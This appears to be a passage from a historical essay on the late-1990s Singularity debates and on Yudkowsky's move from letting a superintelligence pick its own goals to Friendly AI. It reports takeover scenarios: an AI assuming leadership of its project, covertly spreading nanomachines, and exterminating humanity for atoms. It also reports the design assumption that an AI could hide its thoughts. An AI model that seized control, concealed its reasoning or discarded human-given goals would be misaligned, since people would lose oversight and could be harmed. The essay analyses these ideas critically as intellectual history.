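Sullivan also distinguished being unable to predict the future from being unable to imagine it. Nobody in 1798 could have predicted 1898, but he thought Vinge was worried about something worse, that people could not even imagine the possibilities. If people can imagine them, they can at least ask which choices make the bad ones less likely, without knowing which will come about.

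### Probabilities, physics and insects

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, began by interpreting Vinge's "unknowable" as "unpredictable". He argued that people can predict something to some extent if they don't have to give every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. In this sense, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Their predictions might be much less reliable than before, but they could at least try to rule some things out.

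Nielsen looked first to physics. People sometimes said that a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, and concluded that there was no point in thinking further. Nielsen replied that scientists still had much to learn about what those laws allow. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so anyone in the previous half-century could have found this limit on all future technology.

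Computer science also sets limits. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this efficiently in general. A superintelligence could in principle solve it by computing for long enough, but even fairly small cases would take too much time and space.

These limits don't refute Bostrom's version of Unpredictability, which already excepted whatever follows from physics. Leitl had made the same exception. The limits also don't usually help anyone choose between designs, since an AI with good values and an AI with bad ones are equally unable to copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and was not sure people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would change.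 His point about probabilities is more useful to a planner, because the engineers who prefer 0.51 to 0.50 need only a small departure from equal odds.

Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over the areas of life that people care about. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings might have no wish to dominate everyone else. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they live in such different ways. If machines also had little reason to compete with people, parts of human life might stay about as predictable as before.

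Hal Finney questioned Vinge's kind of comparison, in which posthumans are to people as people are to insects, and so seem entirely beyond human understanding. Insects don't understand anything, Finney wrote, so their failure to understand people tells us little. He thought it fairer to ask whether an insect's model of the world works on humans, given how little the model tries to capture. A butterfly keeps away from any large animal as a possible threat, and in this respect its model is right about people, since some do try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive around humans without knowing anything about human thought. Finney concluded that people might be able to predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour, even if posthumans' mental lives were far beyond them.

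This is a good reply to anyone who uses the insect comparison to prove that prediction is impossible, but it is less reassuring about whether the predictions would cover what matters most. A butterfly that is good at avoiding nets cannot anticipate that someone will build houses on its meadow, and the houses matter more. Insects also acquired their models through natural selection. People designing the first superintelligence cannot acquire a model of it this way, because they have not lived alongside one.

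### How the claim ends inquiry

Anders Sandberg, the Swedish transhumanist, was more worried about what the claim did to people who believed it. Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the Singularity, quoted Sandberg at length in his own comment. Sandberg had distinguished three ideas that people called the singularity: a point where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, a horizon beyond which things get too strange for people to predict much, and a change he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable.

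Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because it was the most overwhelming. Many discussions stopped, he wrote, when someone said that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers may end a discussion by calling something the will of God. He thought it also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

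Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even trying to predict what would follow the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead, and to disavow the phrase "completely unknowable", which he was sure Vinge did not believe. Discouraging analysis could make strong unknowability seem better supported than it is, because people who stop looking for things they can predict won't find any, and may take the lack of results as confirmation. This is not evidence against strong unknowability, since a belief can discourage people and still be true.

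In his comment, Alexander Chislenko planned for the future despite the difficulty. He expected a "Concept Horizon" past which people could not think clearly, and preferred this term to "Singularity" because the horizon's location depends on the observer. Yet he believed that technologies already in development would influence the later world, and that his generation had a duty to build tools for the future it wanted. He hoped for a market-like society of many different minds that cooperated without coercion. To make that more likely, he wanted more research on multi-agent systems, game and contract theory, secure communication, and theories of the person that do not assume a fixed identity. His plan relied on initial conditions, much as Vinge had suggested in 1993, but he gave no way to check that this research would push the world in the direction he wanted.

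### Vinge's replies

Vinge wrote that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind. Hanson's commentators more often doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

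That is weak unknowability, which Vinge called the "mild form" of his claim and said he still found very credible. It is much weaker than what he had told *Wired* three years earlier.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones at least in a general way. But he had an intuition against it, which he wrote "still makes me support the strong version of the unknowability claim". He gave several points behind this intuition, including that higher technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from any that people have. He apologised that several of these points depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble distributed computer systems.

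This is an odd way to support strong unknowability. If those assumptions are reliable, people can know something about superhuman minds in advance, and if they are only guesses, they give little reason to think superhuman minds are completely unknowable.

Vinge also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman might not be much deeper than a human mind. In people, too, the self-aware part is probably a small fraction of what goes on in the brain. The superhuman would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because its unconscious parts would sort and compare vast amounts of information. It would be more creative and competent than any human, but the part that made the final decisions might seem quite familiar.

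Vinge defended speculation and did not rebuke his fans. He called speculation fun and wrote that it would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft take-off, a slow transition to superhuman intelligence. He told David Brin, another commentator, that thinking through plausible scenarios could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest.

His condition about a soft take-off is harder to justify. People can correct their forecasts during a slow transition, which may be what he had in mind. They cannot do so during a fast one, so any useful thinking has to happen beforehand. A fast transition is therefore a reason to start thinking earlier, unless it also makes the outcome impossible to predict. The condition matters because Vinge hoped for a slow transition but, in a message to the list during the open discussion, rated a very fast take-off as the most likely scenario.

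Vinge did some of this speculating in the replies. He attached a scenario he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, offering it as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes billions of linked minds that keep merging and separating. He wrote that many people feared the post-human era because of how humans treat animals, but he thought bacteria and business corporations were better models. Very different types of bacteria exchange genes, so the losers in a competition often contribute something to later solutions. When a company fails, few of its people die, and others can use their knowledge. Minds that could merge might compete in the same way, and the result "need not be a cruel world". Vinge thus gave reasons for hope about how the inhabitants of this later world would treat one another, even though he described it as beyond human knowing in one sense.

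On the list, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity was only a horizon, which people would never reach because they would see further as they made themselves more intelligent. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman might see it that way. But he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he doubted whether the one who saw further would still be the same person. Lorrey's point is also little help to people designing an AI before any of this happens, since they have to work with the intelligence they have.

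### Hanson's verdict

Hanson thought he had largely won the argument about unknowability. On 7 September, the second day of the open discussion, he wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson had little objection to "qualitatively less understandable", and he accepted that there might be radically different styles of cognition. He then turned to timing, which he now considered the central issue.

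Hanson was less satisfied nine days later. Vinge had repeated his two statements to the list and added that they did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human world at all. Vinge said he liked to speculate about that form, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough for people to examine, but Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans.

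Hanson's first verdict goes somewhat further than Vinge's own words, since Vinge had said he still supported strong unknowability. But Hanson was right about how Vinge reasoned. Vinge offered no argument for the strong version that he considered decisive, and he kept making predictions that would be impossible if it were true. Bostrom's conclusion that there is no reason to try applies only to the strong version, so it gave nobody in the debate a good reason to stop planning.

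The commentators said much less about which plans would work. Bostrom came closest to telling an AI's designers what to do, because in his proposal the outcome depended on the values they gave it. Yudkowsky warned in his comment that imposing any such goals on an AI was dangerous.

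## Yudkowsky's first answer: let the superintelligence choose its goals

Between 1996 and 1999, Yudkowsky thought that people should build a superintelligence, make it as intelligent as possible, and let it choose its own goals. He argued that people do not know what is good, but that a much smarter mind could find out and would then act on what it found. He also argued that if programmers gave it their own goals, it would misread them or garble them as it rewrote itself.

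On this view, Vinge's claim is a reason to build a superintelligence quickly. If people cannot understand the world after the Singularity, they are poorly equipped to plan it and should leave the planning to a mind that can understand it.

### Confidence about minds nobody could understand

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians. He wrote that the essay was meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and that it explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

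Part of his case rested on what he called a Perceptual Transcend. Everything that people can work out with effort would be obvious to a mind that had gone through one, and it could take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. It would see at a glance a proof that takes a mathematician a week. It could then build new thoughts out of whole proofs, and he did not believe a human brain could follow those thoughts.

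Yudkowsky was nevertheless sure how such minds would behave. On 3 December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", he wrote that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He reasoned from an example in which someone crosses a room to get a tissue, which she wants in order to stop an itch. If she finds a tissue within reach, she has no reason to cross the room, so it is useful to ask what a goal is for. Most human goals, he thought, lead back to desires that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life, and would try to become more intelligent to find it. He expected this goal to be the same for every mind, just as an explanation of why anything exists would be. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically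 speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

Strong unknowability cannot support this position. As Bostrom argued in 1998, people who know nothing about the later world have no reason to prefer one way of getting there to another. Yudkowsky had a preference because he thought he knew that that world's most intelligent inhabitants would discover what was good and do it.

Yudkowsky was less reassuring in his 1998 comment for Hanson's debate, where he warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart. Asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But he was willing to call the Singularity good. He could not work out the ultimate good himself, so he aimed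 at greater intelligence as a step towards it. He wrote that any rational argument against this plan would also occur to the superintelligences, and that if they exterminated people anyway, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims, given the same intelligence, would help by killing themselves. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote more gently that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors".

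Yudkowsky still thought the later world was unknowable, and in September 1998 he told Hanson that this was one of the features his idea of the Singularity shared with Vinge's. Yet *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered what he called "A Series of Educated Guesses" about life after it. He thought people's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value humans, people would die. If they valued humans but did not force them to upgrade, people could live in simulated worlds until they chose to grow up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said that they changed every month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" and didn't need one.

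He also took back some of his earlier confidence. He wrote that he had said the Powers would be ethical without realising that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

In the same essay, Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan that a brain, with about a hundred trillion connections, could never grasp the whole of a process with a quintillion states, even if a person followed every step. But he was inclined to bet that what minds of that size did to people would follow a few simple rules that anyone could understand, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. This view is much closer to weak unknowability, and it weakens the case for leaving an AI's goals alone. People who can state the questions that decide whether they survive could try to influence the answers, so Yudkowsky needed a separate reason to think they would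 fail.

### The case against imposed goals

He proposed this because he thought a self-modifying AI would not keep a goal that programmers had inserted. His example in the 1998 comment was the instruction "serve humans." An AI stores the instruction as symbols whose meanings depend on the rest of the program. If the AI rewrites that program until "humans" includes robots, or "serve" includes "exterminate," it can follow the instruction exactly and still do nothing for people, or kill them.

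Yudkowsky gave programmers a rule he called the Prime Directive of AI: never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the machine. On the Extropians list, Broderick objected that no limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that this was no reason for programmers to put in whatever they liked, and restated the rule more bluntly: "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Programmers should check the AI's reasoning about goals and make sure it knew it could be wrong, but otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". When Michael Lorrey suggested telling the AI to pursue its own rational self-interest, Yudkowsky rejected the idea because nobody was supposed to tell the AI anything.

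Yudkowsky blamed Asimov's robot stories for teaching people that AIs need laws to keep them in order. He thought that readers of later stories, in which robots escape their laws, would want to add more laws, even though in his view the laws drove the machines mad. "You can't give AIs absolute orders because they'll go insane", he wrote. In his comment for Hanson he compared an imposed goal to a false belief. An AI told that two and two make five, he argued, will go on to prove that five equals zero. The proof works, since subtracting 4 from both sides of 4 = 5 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by 5 gives 0 = 5, so one false statement can spread through everything the AI believes.

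But "make people happy" is a goal, not a statement that could be true or false, and an AI could have it and still do all its arithmetic correctly. The comparison works only if a goal without a justification is a kind of mistake, which already assumes that there are facts about which goals are correct.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky put an 85 per cent chance on logical goals being certain to defeat arbitrary ones above some level of intelligence, at least in an AI that humans could design. As evidence, he noted that somewhat more intelligent humans have long replaced evolution's goals with their own. People use contraception, for example, which defeats the purpose for which sexual desire evolved. However, they mostly use it to have more time, money or pleasure, which evolution also made them want. The example shows that minds can drop some goals in favour of others they already have,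 but it is poor evidence that a mind can reason its way to goals without starting from any.

In December 1998 Billy Brown, another list member, proposed a less ambitious AI that would have one goal, stop when it had achieved it, and be unable to rewrite itself while running. Yudkowsky answered that the features Brown wanted to remove were too central to useful intelligence. He said Eurisko, for instance, would "collapse in a heap" if it could not watch and improve itself. He also thought there was little time, because unless nuclear war came first, he expected "grey goo", runaway self-copying nanomachines, to destroy humanity a few years after 2000. He could think of three people he might trust with such power, including himself, but added, "I'd trust an AI over any of us."

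### The interim goal system

An AI with no goals at all would have no reason to do anything. Yudkowsky's solution was the interim goal system, a way for an AI to start acting before it knows what is valuable. He described it in "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced a half-finished version of that text on 7 September, in time for the open discussion of Vinge's ideas. He gave a shorter account in a reply to Bostrom on 24 February 1999. With the last step taken from *Singularity Analysis*, it works like this:

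1. The AI starts with no goals. It considers two possibilities: that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and that every goal has a value of exactly zero. It does not know how likely each one is.
2. It compares its options under each possibility. If every goal is worth zero, all its options are equally good, so this possibility never favours one over another.
3. It therefore acts as if some goal, G, has value. It need not believe that G exists, and it has no idea what G is.
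4. It uses its general knowledge to find steps that would help with G. Thinking about G is one such step. Becoming more intelligent is another, because a smarter mind is more likely to discover G and achieve it.
5. When it is superintelligent, it finds out what G is and pursues it directly.

Yudkowsky thought this design had a built-in safety feature. Everything the AI does depends on a chain of reasoning, so if the reasoning goes wrong, the AI stops acting. An AI with imposed goals would keep acting even after it had started to think irrationally. A superintelligence would also stop acting if it became certain that every goal had zero value.

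The safety feature covers fewer cases than Yudkowsky suggested. Faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer rather than no answer. For example, a navigation program with a bad map normally sends the driver down the wrong road, and only some errors make it stop. The other route to shutdown requires the AI to be completely certain that nothing has value. Under step 2, an AI that thinks there is one chance in a billion that something has value will behave exactly like one that thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

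Two days after his reply to Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined what would happen if he and Bostrom each built an AI. The AIs differed only in their goals. Bostrom's started with the goal "maximize joy", with no justification attached, while Yudkowsky's had worked out through the interim system that pleasure was probably good. Both had precautions, such as not harming humans. At first they would make the same choices, but then each would replace its goal system with a more efficient one. Yudkowsky had realised only that day that such a replacement was likely.

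Yudkowsky's AI could rewrite its reasons in the new format and keep nearly the same goals. If it failed to think ahead, it would lose the reasons and shut down. Bostrom's AI might decide that its unexplained goal was an accident of the old format, drop it, and keep running, putting together new goals from a store of knowledge that nobody had designed for the purpose. In *Summary*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the lesson as "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." He said this was "pure systems logic" and had nothing to do with morality.

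Keeping a goal in more than one place is sensible engineering. But Yudkowsky was describing two imaginary machines, and he made Bostrom's AI change its goal system without first checking whether the new one would still produce joy. An AI whose goal was joy would have good reason to check. He conceded that if either designer had done the job properly, both AIs would have asked for advice before changing their goals.

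His AI was also less free of imposed values than his rule implied. He told Bostrom that he would be happier if programmers "manipulated the heuristics and knowledge base" to get the interim goals they wanted. The programmers would then steer the AI through its beliefs instead of direct orders.

### The arithmetic

Step 2 is also Yudkowsky's argument for building a superintelligence in the first place. Let $p$ be the probability that something has value. If something does, let $b$ be the expected value of building a superintelligence and $n$ the expected value of not building one. If nothing has value, both are worth zero. The expected value of building is then $p \times b + (1-p) \times 0$, and the expected value of not building is $p \times n + (1-p) \times 0$. The difference between them is

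$$p \times (b - n).$$

If $b$ is 60 and $n$ is 10, building is ahead by 45 when $p$ is 0.9 and by 0.5 when $p$ is 0.01. Building stays ahead unless $p$ is exactly zero, so someone deciding what to do can ignore the possibility that nothing has value.

This part of the argument is valid. A possibility drops out of the decision if all the options are worth the same under it, because adding the same amount to each option does not change which is better. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), the argument would work just as well if every outcome were worth 100.

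If value depends on human minds, kindness and music matter because of what people are like, and a different kind of mind could be extremely intelligent without ever coming to value them. An AI left to find its own goals would then miss everything of value, while an AI that people had carefully given human values might not.

The table compares these two policies using invented probabilities. The best outcome is worth 100, and the careful policy has a 90 per cent chance of working. If a smarter mind can discover what is good, the careful policy achieves the best outcome whenever it works, because the AI could still make the discovery and revise its values. Bostrom had suggested such an arrangement in February 1999, with respect for human rights as the starting value. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with it as a rational outcome of the debate, though he would worry about the AI's sanity.

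| Hypothesis | Probability | Impose nothing | Carefully give it human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smarter mind can discover what is good | 0.40 | 100 | 90 |
| Nothing has value | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Value depends on human minds | 0.10 | 0 | 90 |
| **Expected value** | | **40** | **45** |

The middle row still has no effect, but the last one makes the careful policy better. With these probabilities, imposing nothing is the better choice only if the careful policy works less than 80 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, the careful policy's expected value falls to 35.

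Yudkowsky put that figure low because he expected imposed goals to break, and because he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone before the designers finished their work. His case for imposing no goals therefore rested on two predictions about technology, which the cancelling argument did not support.

He had noticed the last hypothesis, or something close to it. In the 1998 comment he wrote that if morality was arbitrary and came from evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong". But he dealt with this by ranking rational goals above arbitrary ones in his decision procedure, even when the rational goals were only hypothetical. This in effect deletes the last row of the table without showing that its probability is zero.

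### Whether moral knowledge exists, and whether it moves anyone

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that there are moral facts for a superintelligence to discover, and that a mind that discovers them will act on them. He stated the first assumption in 1998, when he wrote that in his reasoning he treated moral questions as questions of truth.

His main support for it was a comparison with the First Cause. He thought a series of causes must end in something that needs no cause, and that a series of reasons for a goal must likewise end in a goal that justifies itself. But a series of reasons can also end in a desire that has no justification. The person with the tissue wants the itch to stop, and if someone asks why, she may have no further reason to give. Yudkowsky recognized that human reasons often end this way and called such desires arbitrary, but he did not show that reasons could end in anything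 better. His definition of the Meaning of Life describes what it would have to be like and is not evidence that it exists.

Moral facts may nevertheless exist, as many philosophers think. If they do, a superintelligence might be much better than people at finding them, as it would be at finding proofs. However, some of those facts might be about human beings. If breaking a promise is wrong because of what promises mean to people, an AI would have to study people to find this out, and it might never have a reason to do so.

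The second assumption is harder to defend. A chess program could have a database entry recording that its opponent is a sick child who would love to win, and it would still play to win, because nothing in the program connects that entry to its choice of moves. Human beings usually feel some pull towards what they believe is right, even though they often fail to do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky wrote that he used to think of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind would lead to what human beings mean by "right". Even if such an argument existed, its conclusion might strike people as pointless or horrible.

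A partial defence of the interim goal system is that Yudkowsky was designing a particular AI, and could build it to adopt as its goals whatever it concluded was valuable. By March 1999 he had also separated the system from objective morality. He wrote that the AI only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and that readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. The AI would then act on its findings because its makers had designed it to.

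This saves the second assumption by giving up the claim to impose nothing, since the programmers put in the disposition to seek and do whatever is most correct. The words "to the AI" raise another problem. If correctness is relative to the AI, and the AI starts with no values, it is unclear what the AI would be trying to discover, or why the answer should be good for anyone else.

### Second thoughts

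Vinge replied in 1998 to Yudkowsky's comment, which had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He felt "great emotional resonance" with it ("Yes, yes! I want to say"), and took this as a reason to be careful. Many of the most successful ideologies, he wrote, had paired those two claims, and the pairing persuaded people "independent of the truth of the underlying claims". People have less reason to ask whether something is good if they hear it is coming anyway, and are glad to hear it is coming if they already think it good. Vinge added that both claims are sometimes true, and advised comparing events as they unfolded with the scenarios people had imagined.

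Yudkowsky (2008) later explained in *My Childhood Death Spiral* how he had persuaded himself. Adults used to tell him that wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and he thought they were avoiding an unpleasant truth. He had used intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that moral reasoning requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough.

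Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, dated his first real doubt to 2000. It occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He reasoned that if nothing was right, it would not be right to respect their wishes either. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them, and the conflict might prevent a good outcome if life did have meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer to live in either case. Yudkowsky did not want to accept his money under false pretenses.

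So Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality for an AI that found no values of its own. He saw this as a small repair to a theory he still believed, but it required him to think for the first time about how to write human values into a machine, which he had previously argued against doing.

These posts are recollections, and Yudkowsky wrote that he could not bear to reread his old work and was unsure of the order of some events. But he also wrote about this point at the time, in a message to the Extropians on 14 September 2000. He said that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there was no "meaning of life". He had moved to a plan with two branches, one for objective morality and one for subjective morality.

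In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky says he gave up the old view completely only some time after 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He already had two other examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and the third made him see that they all steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. It makes no sense to say that the effect in the story might realise its outcome was foolish and pick a wiser one. He came to think of a superintelligence in the same way, as a machine that would steer towards whatever its design specified, a point Bostrom had made in 1998 using park benches.

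He then re-examined the interim goal system and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". In 1998 he had accepted that a superintelligence might exterminate people, but he had assumed it would have an excellent reason. Now he thought that his design, so far as it was coherent at all, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools: "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This follows from step 4, because an AI that acts for an unknown goal has reason to collect whatever would help with almost any goal. If no such goal exists, the AI will keep collecting until it is certain of that.

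## Why the Singularity Institute turned to designing goals

Yudkowsky began designing goals because he had begun to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was good and then do it. If intelligence did not guarantee this, somebody had to choose what the first superintelligence would want. In 2001 he still quoted Vinge's sentence about the breakdown of extrapolation and thought it was true, so he needed reasons to think that people could choose well without seeing past Vinge's horizon. He gave several in passing in his texts of 2000 and 2001.

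### From "better thinking" to Friendly AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote little about what a superintelligence should want. The plan ended with an AI called Elisson. Its programmers would explain "better thinking" to it as a goal, meaning that it should get better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. Elisson would improve itself until it could take over leadership of the project, and would then develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Microscopic machines would spread in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and then, Yudkowsky wrote, "we find out what's on the other side of dawn".

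The plan would have given a great deal of power to a machine whose makers had taught it only to think better. It makes more sense alongside the interim goal system, in which the AI was supposed to find out for itself what was valuable. Yudkowsky later marked much of the plan obsolete in a note, giving strategic and technical reasons. He did not mention the AI's goals there, even though the surviving copy dates from 25 April 2001, a week after he had released a book-length draft on Friendly AI.

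The change shows up in September 2000, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians that programmers could give an AI default goals. That month he also put aside "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small addition to it. He announced the result on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The addition had taken eight months by his count and came to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. He had evidently thought at first that goals were a minor part of the problem.

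The worry about Brian Atkins's money comes from Yudkowsky's recollections of 2008. The Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gives a more general reason for working on goals. It says that behaviour that seems natural to people depends on complicated machinery in the brain, which took millions of years to evolve. Such behaviour won't appear in a program by itself, any more than a pepperoni pizza will grow on a palm tree. Robots therefore shouldn't rebel out of resentment as they do in films, since nobody will have programmed them to resent their makers. But the same reasoning applies to kindness, so programmers who want an AI to care about people have to build that in.

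Yudkowsky (2000) took a less settled view in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised on 19 April 2001, the day after he released the Friendly AI draft. He recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer claimed to know whether its ethics would involve anything like kindness or love. He wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He also allowed that superintelligences might break people up for their atoms and be right to do so. He thought that even if everyone somehow knew this would happen, creating something better might be a goal that all of humanity could share.

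That is hard to reconcile with Friendly AI, which by definition does not harm people. Yudkowsky (2001) moved further toward the new view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the version released that June. In the glossary he called objective morality "probably nonexistent" and told readers of his earlier work that his design no longer depended on it. He was therefore publishing both views in the spring of 2001, which fits his later recollection that he did not fully abandon the old one until after 2002.

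Yudkowsky did not soften his view of the horizon in the same way. In the same glossary he described any mind smarter than people as "fundamentally incomprehensible". On 30 July 2001 he reposted a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, had published the year before. The letter defined the Singularity as the arrival of minds smarter than people, with "the breakdown of our predictions as a result".

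### Whether effort depends on the forecast

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that people who want a Singularity should divide their efforts in roughly the same way, even if they disagree about what lies beyond it. One person might expect rapid economic growth to end poverty and hunger. Another might expect the planet's mass to become computers, with everyone living in a private paradise. A third might believe in the event horizon and see no point in predicting anything, because a dog or a Neanderthal could not have predicted the present.

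The logic is sound, though limited. Someone can ignore a question about the later world if the same action is best whatever the answer. Similarly, a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child does not need to know which of two strains will arrive this winter if the vaccine works against both.

But the first two people agree on the point that matters, that the Singularity will be good. Suppose a fourth expects a superintelligence to kill everyone unless its makers choose its goals with great care. She will want to fund work on goals where the others would fund speed, and she may want to stop a careless project that they would support. Yudkowsky's own behaviour is evidence against him here, because after he became less sure that a superintelligence would be good, he spent eight months writing about its goals.

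If the third person holds strong unknowability, she has no reason to expect the Singularity to be better than its absence, a point Bostrom had made in 1998. She might still want a Singularity if she knew that the alternative was terrible, and Yudkowsky argued that it was. He wrote in the *Principles* that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because intelligence "can have conscience" and need not be blindly destructive.

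Part of this argument holds even under strong unknowability. If a war fought with nanotechnology would kill everyone, an unknown future looks better than a known extinction, at least to someone who thinks the unknown future is unlikely to be worse than death. A strict believer in strong unknowability could not make even that judgment. The remark about conscience conflicts with strong unknowability because it is a claim about how superhuman minds might behave.

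That leaves a reason to build a superintelligence quickly but no reason to work on its goals, and it may even be a reason not to work on them. In the FAQ at the end of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's rule was to stop improving an AI and let it go ahead once the extra safety from waiting was small compared with the risk that nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI would cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

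Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose an AI released today has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, and each year of delay carries a 5 per cent chance that a war kills everyone first. If another year of work would raise the AI's chance to 90 per cent, waiting gives a 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, chance of a good outcome, so the programmers should wait. If the work would raise it only to 82 per cent, waiting gives about 78 per cent, and they should release it now.

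If strong unknowability is true, nobody has grounds for thinking that another year's work on goals would raise the chance of a good outcome. Waiting would then only add to the risk of war, so the programmers should release the first AI that works. Yudkowsky recommended something close to this until 1999. When he decided to spend time on Friendliness despite his fear of nanotechnology, he was assuming that people could know enough about a superhuman mind to make it safer, so his new policy depended on weak unknowability.

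He had such knowledge in mind when he wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that people could set lower bounds on the Singularity but not upper ones. For instance, a mind that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories and use them to start building nanotechnology. It might also do things that nobody has thought of, but it could do at least that much. Designers can infer from such a lower bound that the AI's goals will matter, because the AI will be powerful enough to act on them, but they can't infer which goals to choose.

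### Planning for the hardest case

Yudkowsky thought that designers could cope with an uncertain future by preparing for its most difficult version. He gave the example of a toll bridge. A conservative accountant, trying not to overestimate the income, assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across it, while a conservative engineer, trying to keep the bridge up, assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

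In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he wrote that the cautious assumption for a forecaster is often the opposite of the cautious one for someone designing a Friendly AI. He set the two side by side, along these lines:

| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the AI take to pass human level? | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| How much does its mind change on the way? | A little | Drastically |
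| What limits its power? | The economy and the existing balance of power | Nothing, because it has its own nanotechnology |
| What happens if the first version has a fault? | Someone switches it off | Nobody gets a second try |

He also wanted designers to assume that the hardware would make errors, the AI could hide its thoughts, and the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes. An AI that stayed Friendly under these conditions would probably stay Friendly if it only ran a city's traffic lights, but a design that was safe for traffic lights might fail in a more powerful machine.

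Yudkowsky's second reason to concentrate on the powerful machine was the number of lives at stake. A traffic system could endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could endanger everyone. With six billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence puts six million lives at risk on average, about as many as the certainty of a traffic system. Yudkowsky said he was not a strict utilitarian, but he thought this calculation was a valid consideration in choosing which case to prepare for.

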